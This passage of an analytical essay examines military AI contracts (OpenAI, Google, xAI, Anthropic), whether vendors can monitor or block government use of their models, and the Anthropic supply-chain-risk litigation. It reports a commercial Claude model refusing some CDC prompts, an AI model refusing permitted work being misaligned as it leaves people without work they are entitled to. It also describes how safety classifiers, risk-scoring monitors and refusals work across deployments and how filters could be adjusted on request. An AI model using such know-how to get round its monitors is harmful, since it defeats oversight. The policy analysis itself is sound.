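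Both qualifying phrases could still weaken the ban a lot. "Consistent with applicable laws" might simply stress that the law already forbids domestic surveillance, or it might mean that the ban extends only as far as the law does, so that lawful surveillance remains allowed. Tillipman finds the phrase unclear by itself but leans towards the more permissive reading, because the rest of the published agreement also defines its limits by existing law. The sentence about commercial data supports the stricter reading. The government can already buy such data lawfully, so mentioning it would have added little if every lawful use were still allowed.

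The word "intentionally" raises a different problem. An analyst might ask the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in a large set of phone records, and the model might also produce details about hundreds of Americans whom the analyst did not set out to monitor. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and Warren has asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow it. Tillipman warns that unless the contract defines "domestic surveillance" to include such foreseeable by-products, the exception could make the rule ineffective.

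OpenAI adds that the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the new sentences OpenAI published includes that promise.

OpenAI relies at least as much on its safety stack as on this contract wording. It runs the safeguards itself, says it has "full discretion" over them, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It says other companies reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's willingness to supply Claude Gov without its real-time classifiers partly supports that claim. A classifier can block a forbidden use when someone attempts it, which a contract cannot do.

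Nobody outside the deal knows what happens if OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims control over safeguards that might prevent some of them. Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic constraining the military and then signed a deal that appears to give OpenAI considerable control over what its system will do. Altman has not claimed much authority. He told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and said he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

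### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google's reported terms also give the government the final say on safeguards. Google has not published the contract, and the details come from The Information's account, as summarised in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

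According to Reuters, the two sides also agree in Google's contract that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should" usually expresses a wish, while "shall" creates a duty. The qualification about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance under appropriate human oversight and control. Google's text is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, since it expressly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons.

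Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of the contract and that other parts may undermine the guarantee. He said Google's contract gives no such guarantee. As he reads that contract, Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Google says publicly that it remains committed to the consensus against both uses "without appropriate human oversight", and describes the deal as access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms.

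Less is public about xAI. On February 23, it became the first of Anthropic's rivals to accept "all lawful use" for classified systems. It had already told the Pentagon that it was fine with this standard at any level of classification, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). No report describes any exceptions. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers, all for "lawful operational use". They include chipmakers and cloud companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, and a start-up, Reflection, that had not yet publicly released a model.

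It is unclear how far these contracts differ. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the eight companies had identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's May terms were the same as those it had announced in February. If the terms changed, the clauses on OpenAI's website may no longer be in force.

The June presidential memorandum makes OpenAI's arrangement harder to sustain. It sets out a White House policy that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that national security staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's classifier, which can block requests and which the company can update by itself, looks a lot like it gives OpenAI such an ability. Google's duty to adjust its filters on request fits the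 policy much better. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) takes this to cover AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, although the text refers only to a pattern of conduct.

### Who interprets the terms, and when remedies arrive

Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that they opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman argues that their approaches differ mainly in who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions whose meaning did not depend on the government's view of the law. OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets and applies every day. OpenAI and the Pentagon may well agree today about what the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches) requires. But that agreement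 would end if the government's lawyers changed their minds, and the government would act on its new view before anyone else could review it.

In her view, this is also why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms. They carried no risk that a company would switch off a model mid-operation over a disagreement about what was allowed. On this account, the Pentagon cared more about who would decide disputed cases than about whether the contract mentioned surveillance.

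A contract clause that only repeats the law can still give the vendor a legal claim it would not otherwise have. OpenAI generally could not sue on behalf of strangers whose constitutional rights the Pentagon had violated. But if the Pentagon had promised OpenAI that it would respect those rights, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology.

A vendor with a standard federal contract usually has to keep performing during a dispute, so a decision on its claim may come months or years after the use it objects to. Meanwhile, the government can order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience. In an Other Transaction agreement, the two sides could agree on a faster remedy, such as a pause while an arbitrator decides, or on no remedy at all. OpenAI has not said which kind of contract it signed.

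OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Termination would stop further misuse if OpenAI found out about it, but it would also end all legitimate use of the model and could not undo past misuse. It may also be unrealistic. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic had promised to keep its models available during any transition.

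### One request under four contracts

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone-location records for an American city. It uses a model to work out where each phone's owner lives and works, who they meet, and which clinics and churches they visit. The office's lawyers have approved this as part of a counterintelligence mission. Legal experts told Nolan that existing law lets the government buy data like this from brokers and feed it to AI systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military may use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions, but this office's mission meets that condition.

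Anthropic's exception would forbid the project even though it is lawful, because the project is very close to the example in Amodei's statement. Smaller projects would be open to dispute, since Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence and it is unclear whether tracking 300 phones near a naval base would count as "mass" surveillance. The prohibition would also be hard to enforce, because in February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how agencies used Claude Gov. If the office used Claude through Palantir, its own contract might not contain the exception.

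Under OpenAI's February wording, the office could have argued that the records were not private and that its monitoring was not unconstrained. The March amendment appears to forbid the project, because the project is a deliberate effort to track Americans with commercially acquired data. The office could still argue that the ban does not cover lawful surveillance, or that it is only looking for foreign agents and the other profiles are incidental. I doubt the second argument would convince a neutral judge when the request is for a profile of every resident, but the office would not need to convince a judge before it started. In practice, an OpenAI classifier might block the project, and the two sides would then have to settle whether OpenAI was entitled to do that.

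Under Google's reported terms, the office could go ahead. The contract discourages mass surveillance, but an official could argue that the analysts who check the profiles provide "appropriate human oversight". If the model refused, the government could ask Google to adjust the filter, and Google would have to help. No publicly known xAI term would prevent the office from going ahead, although Grok might still refuse because of its training.

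OpenAI does better in this comparison than much of the early criticism suggested. Its amended text names purchased data, which is what Anthropic had asked for, and on the most natural reading it would forbid the project. But Anthropic's version would give the office less room to decide the question in its own favour.

### Should a company or a government set the limits?

The first argument for letting the government decide how it uses AI is accountability. A president answers to voters, generals answer to civilian leaders, and courts and Congress can check them all, whereas an AI company's executives answer to its owners. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product will support, unelected people have some control over national defence. The White House memorandum refers to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. A second, practical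 argument is that soldiers who depend on a system need to know that its maker will not withdraw it during a dispute over what "autonomous" means.

Supporters of this view can add that vendors do not reliably protect the public interest. OpenAI and Google both dropped military restrictions they had adopted voluntarily, and a company that can relax its rules for commercial reasons could tighten them for equally bad reasons. Even Amodei accepts much of the argument. He says military decisions belong to the government, not private companies, and that the Pentagon may choose contractors who share its vision.

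A company that declines to sell something does not take any decision away from the government, as long as the government can buy it elsewhere. Tillipman points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that this is the normal result of buying commercial products on commercial terms. The argument for government control is stronger when there are few sellers. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged the leading companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms together, because the scarcity of frontier models gave them leverage. If they had all refused, a handful of companies would have been setting military policy, at least for a while. I think that makes joint refusal harder to justify than Anthropic's refusal alone.

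Amodei argues for vendor limits on the grounds that the law was written before this technology existed. Location and browsing records have been on sale for years, but turning them into an account of one person's life used to take a lot of human work, which protected most people even where the law did not. A model can now do that work for everyone in a city. The government still needs no warrant to buy the records, so "any lawful use" includes profiling on a scale that legislators never had to consider when they wrote the surveillance laws. Amodei notes that the intelligence agencies themselves have acknowledged the privacy concerns.

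Hardly any statute limits the use of AI in weapons, and the relevant limits are policies that the Pentagon writes. A standard of lawfulness is also difficult for outsiders to apply because, as Just Security argues, what counts as lawful can depend on classified interpretations that neither the public nor the vendor can see.

One objection is that the law may not be out of date. Congress knows that the government buys personal data, since members of both parties have opposed the practice, but it has not banned these purchases. Perhaps that is a decision, even if it is a bad one. The argument that the law is out of date also has no obvious limit, since a company could say the same of any law it dislikes. Anthropic answers that it asked for only two exceptions and had never objected to a particular operation. That makes its position reasonable in this case, but it does not provide a rule for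 companies that ask for more exceptions.

I find the argument that the law is outdated persuasive on bulk profiling, where the change in what is possible is large and easy to describe. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, but Anthropic does not need it there, because a manufacturer that thinks its product is too unreliable for a task has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that use, whatever the law allows.

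The argument from democracy also has less force against a limit in a contract than against one that a vendor imposes later. If officials of an elected government sign a contract that bars profiling Americans, they have accepted that limit democratically. The Pentagon seems to have done roughly this with OpenAI in March. It is harder to say who should decide what the contract means if the two sides later disagree. Anthropic wanted to keep that power, and the Pentagon wanted it too. A court would be more neutral than either, but under the usual procedures it would probably rule long after the office had finished its profiles.

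## Can a vendor see how its model is used on government networks?

A vendor can do little to enforce a limit on surveillance or weapons if it cannot find out when a customer breaks it. How much the vendor can find out depends mostly on who runs the computers. When an agency uses a model on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can log the requests and block some of them. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic can do neither. OpenAI says its arrangement with the Pentagon lets it check that its limits are followed, but it has published no evidence of how well this works.

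### Four places to run a model

A vendor that hosts the model on its own cloud controls nearly everything. It receives requests on its own servers and can log them (within any data terms the agency negotiated), run classifiers and replace the model when it likes.

A government-only cloud is a separate set of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for public agencies. The cloud company operates the servers, so the AI vendor sees only what the contract allows. A classified network is also cut off from the internet, so information reaches the vendor only if someone with a clearance carries it out or works inside the network. The government has good reason to restrict access, because a log of what intelligence analysts ask a chatbot would be a valuable secret.

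In the last setting, the whole model sits on a device in the field, such as a drone or a laptop. The vendor learns nothing about how the model is used until someone brings the device back, and it may not find out even then.

| Setting | Who holds the logs | Who runs the classifiers | Who can change refusals | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own cloud | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, at any time | The vendor installs them |
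| Government-only cloud | Probably the agency or the cloud company | Depends on the contract | The vendor, through a new model or any classifier it runs there | The host installs them after security approval |
| Classified network run by others (Anthropic's case) | Not Anthropic | Nobody runs one that can block; a monitor records risk scores | Anthropic, but only by training a new model | The Pentagon tests and approves each replacement |
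| Device in the field | Whoever has the device, if it keeps logs | Whoever set up the device, if anyone | Nobody, until someone replaces the software | Someone loads them onto the device |

The entries for the classified network come from court records about Claude. The entries for government-only clouds and field devices are mostly inferred from how such systems work, and a contract could change them.

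Trained refusals are the only safeguard that works in all four places, because they are part of the model's weights. But they are crude. A model given location records to sort by phone cannot distinguish foreign soldiers' phones from those of Ohio residents unless the request contains a clue.

### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

The best evidence about a classified deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California, which Judge Lin decided on August 27, 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relies heavily on sworn statements from Anthropic's managers, which the government did not rebut.

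According to those statements, Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further role in deployment. It cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court therefore describes the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so lack of clearance was not the obstacle.

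Anthropic also told an appeals court in April that it has no "kill switch" for a deployed model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing unable to interfere with Claude, because the Pentagon was calling it a sabotage risk. But the Pentagon runs these systems and was in a good position to contradict the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the contract talks, declared on March 17 that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, no longer made that claim. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by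 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that by the time of the appeal the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Short of an outside inspection, this is strong evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut off the model once it is deployed on these systems.

Anthropic's influence comes earlier, when it trains the model. The appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon in September, pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could keep an old model it trusts, but that model would soon fall behind. Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of public release makes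 the military more dependent on each round of training.

The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. Its staff and the cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and a baseline. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. They should catch a model that refuses routine work, but they are less likely to catch a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The government argued that an altered model could contain flaws that are hard to detect, a concern that applies to every vendor's models. But it gave the California court no evidence that its tests would miss such flaws, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering.

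### Can OpenAI verify its limits?

OpenAI, by contrast, says that running its own classifiers in the cloud will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed" and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

This plan would give OpenAI much more visibility and control than Anthropic had. OpenAI could change what the system blocks without training a new model, and its employees could investigate suspicious requests. The plan is technically plausible, since classifiers can run on classified servers and employees with security clearances can work on those systems.

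But OpenAI published this the day after reaching the agreement, so it was describing a plan rather than results. It has not published what the classifiers look for, whether they block requests or only flag them, or who keeps the logs. It also has not said how many cleared employees there are, what they can read, or whom they may tell if they find a violation. "In the loop" could mean that a researcher reads flagged requests every morning, or that one is available when an engineer has a question. Anthropic had a clearance and its model had a monitor, but the company still could not see the prompts.

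Even with complete access to the text, a vendor could not always tell what its model was being used for. Suppose the office that bought a city's phone-location records removes the names, sends the model rows of coordinates with ID numbers, and asks where each phone is at night. A classifier might not be able to distinguish this from a study of bus routes. A cleared researcher who can ask the office what the data is for has a better chance of finding out. The staff may therefore be the more valuable part of OpenAI's plan, although the company has described their role only vaguely.

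The limit on weapons has a similar gap. OpenAI might be able to see the targets its model proposed, but not whether an officer examined each one before someone fired.

### The operation in Venezuela

If press accounts are right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor to learn about one military operation. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, but *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the same. What Claude did is unclear, and the Journal acknowledged this, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.

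Anonymous accounts of what Anthropic did next differ. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude. The Journal reported that an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used Claude. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* says the conversation took place at a regular check-in between the two companies and gave the Palantir executive the impression that Anthropic disapproved. In a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, a senior defence official told Semafor that the Palantir executive then reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

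Anthropic has called its inquiry routine. It said it could not comment on whether Claude was used in any operation, and that it had not discussed specific operations with partners outside routine technical conversations. Its spokesperson also said, according to Newser, that the company works closely with partners "to ensure compliance" with its usage policies. Anthropic cannot ensure this, because it cannot see the prompts and depends on what its partners choose to tell it.

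The court record contains much less of this. Michael declared that, in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took action against Anthropic, that the company had no objection.

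Michael himself made the connection to Venezuela on a podcast. According to Fortune (2026), he recalled thinking, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", and said the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were on one supplier. His fear was partly justified, because Claude's training could have led it to refuse a request, though Anthropic could not have shut the model down from outside.

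The raid may not have broken Anthropic's rules. The policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Michael wrote that the use Anthropic had questioned was "clearly permitted".

Anthropic would have had little need to ask Palantir if it had had access to the logs. Palantir was both its source and a business partner with its own Pentagon relationship to protect. The question alone caused alarm, which now gives other vendors a reason not to ask.

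### The campaign in Iran

The evidence about Iran is also mostly anonymous. The Washington Post's report that Claude was proposing targets through Palantir's Maven system is the most specific account. TechSpot states, without giving a source, that the military used Claude in the war. The military has confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" and that humans make the final decisions, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

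The Pentagon plausibly kept using Claude during the war, because the order to stop using Anthropic's products allowed six months to phase them out and the war began within days of the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that the government kept using Claude Gov after labelling the company a supply chain risk.

How Anthropic learned of this use is not publicly known. Companies hear from customers how their models are used, and Amodei could list broad categories such as intelligence analysis and simulation, but that is much less than knowing what happened in a particular campaign. Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have checked the Post's report against its own records.

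Such records might not have resolved much. Scientific American asks whether anyone at Anthropic could tell where analysis ends and targeting begins when Claude works inside Palantir's systems. Suppose Claude proposes 100 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, which is 36 seconds each. Claude's output would be the same if the officer had spent a week on them. Whether this use stays within Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons depends on what the officer does, and the evidence of that would be in Palantir's software or the military's files.

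### Enforcing a limit means being able to interrupt

A vendor that can block forbidden uses of its model can also block legitimate ones by accident. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with partner companies and the government to fix it. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. But a refusal that delays a health agency's work could lead to deaths in a military unit.

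The Pentagon objects to such interruptions even when the vendor means well. Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The court describes this as an offer of flexibility, but Michael saw it as giving Anthropic an "approval role" in operations. Understandably, no commander would want to make that call during a missile attack.

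However, monitoring how a model is used does not require the power to stop it. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores and cannot interfere with the model. If cleared vendor staff or an independent inspector could read those scores and the prompts behind them, someone outside the user's chain of command could detect a violation without being able to halt an operation. The vendor would still have some leverage, since it could complain, end the contract or withhold the next model, and the Pentagon might object to that leverage too.

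This kind of monitoring would work better for Anthropic's limit on surveillance than for its limit on weapons. A project to profile a city's residents takes weeks or months, so an inspector who reads the logs a week late could still stop most of it, but would be too late to prevent an unlawful strike. To enforce the weapons limit in time, someone has to be able to interrupt the system while it is running, and the Pentagon is least willing to give a vendor that power during a strike.

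## Can a government make a vendor drop its limits?

The Pentagon got Anthropic to drop most of its limits in ordinary negotiations. In autumn 2025, when the two were discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop nearly all its limits except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon then tried to force it to drop those two. Anthropic has kept both, but the Pentagon has won the right, at least for now, to exclude it from defence work.

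### From ultimatum to blacklist

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions.

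These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is too important to do without. Only the second would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon did not carry it out.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), which blocked the measures in March, pointed out that this order would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude even to run a customer service chatbot.

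The official justification came after the announcement. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That would be a strange message to send to a company he seriously expected to sabotage his systems. It makes more sense if the designation was meant to punish or pressure Anthropic.

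More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government did not rebut these figures in court.

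### Two laws about supply chain risk

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have treated them very differently. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it worried that foreign spies or other enemies could tamper with defence computer systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain the decision to Congress.

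The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, which lets executive agencies exclude risky suppliers and their subcontractors. Its definition of supply chain risk covers the risk that "any person" may commit similar acts or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but the Pentagon skipped this step, citing an urgent national security interest.

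Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a FASCSA exclusion of this kind.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
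| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Exclusion upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, because Congress had written that definition for covert attacks and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential enemy by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

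The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress did not discuss them. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, whose job at the time was to get Anthropic to sign a contract. This is a conflict of interest on the government's side, because the official assessing the supplier had a reason to want leverage over it.

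Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways. First, it had not given Anthropic notice. If Anthropic had seen the memo before the decision, the company could have corrected Michael's belief that it could disable Claude during an operation. Second, the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on Michael's statement in the memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming more hostile in the press.

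The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military suppliers cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but argued that the order had no legal effect.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she made clear that the Pentagon could still choose another AI vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Her ruling therefore protects a company from being punished for its opinions but gives it no right to sell to the government on its own terms.

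### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the FASCSA exclusion. Anthropic's rehearing petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quotes the majority as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this a "certainty", given the company's restrictions. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought the law applied to a supplier's actions regardless of its reasons.

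The majority then asked whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable. It relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's reported objection to a military operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

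The evidence for this was weak. The refusals came from the commercial Claude at the CDC, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The two courts also differ on how the limits work. Lin considered them purely contractual, while Katsas thought the company was "willing and able" to enforce such limits through training. Both could be right if Lin was describing the deployed model and Katsas was thinking of later ones. But then the risk is what Anthropic might do in future, and the Pentagon can test each new model before installing it.

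The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. The majority considered the missing notice harmless because the Pentagon sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected the reply on June 3. But a chance to reply is not worth much after the official has announced a final decision, especially when the supplier had no chance to respond beforehand.

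Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In Lawfare, Kevin Frazier makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest a different purpose (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

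Henderson's interpretation seems better, because under the majority's, almost any deliberate choice about how a product works could count as manipulation. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010, so it presumably wanted a broader law. But the change could have broadened who the law covers without broadening which acts it covers. A criminal or a disgruntled employee can sabotage a system without being an enemy of the United States, and "any person" would cover them even on Henderson's reading.

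Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can qualify as manipulation if they risk disrupting what the government wants to do. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling has consequences well beyond Anthropic. If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, they could interrupt an operation more directly than anything in Claude Gov. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably exclude OpenAI too if the two disagreed over what the safeguards should block.

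### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. It was applying a different law with a broader definition, so one designation could be unlawful and the other lawful even though Hegseth made both on the same day.

Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the order to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit's lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A shipbuilder, for example, could still use Claude for payroll but might have to stop using it to design a warship. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do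 to apply the exclusion broadly.

The courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts were considering the same few days in February and March. Lin found that the measures punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

The timing gives the D.C. Circuit some support. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and the condition was that Anthropic sign the contract, not that it keep quiet. However, the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks. The government also told the California court that it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, which makes the refusal to sign a less convincing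 reason for the exclusion.

The contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why agencies with no military role had to stop using it or why defence contractors had to cut unrelated commercial ties. These broader measures look much more like punishment than the Pentagon's removal of Claude does. But the same officials ordered all of them within a week, so their anger probably influenced the removal too.

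### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its arguments. Anthropic says the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, excuses his failure to give notice and ignores evidence of retaliation. It also says a US company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which courts have said should normally get notice before the government labels them.

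A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. MeriTalk reports that, in their view, a genuine assessment requires an agency to identify a specific threat, estimate the consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasons before acting. They believe the Pentagon started with the conclusion. They also argue that the exclusion could deprive the government of valuable technology, such as the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

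*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government replied on November 18 that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. This is hard to accept, because the ruling could apply to any contractor whose product has built-in limits. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the panel's ruling may not be final.

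The earlier stages of the case suggest that the speed of a ruling matters as much as the final result. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will have had many months to replace Claude.

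### The contract clause for civilian agencies

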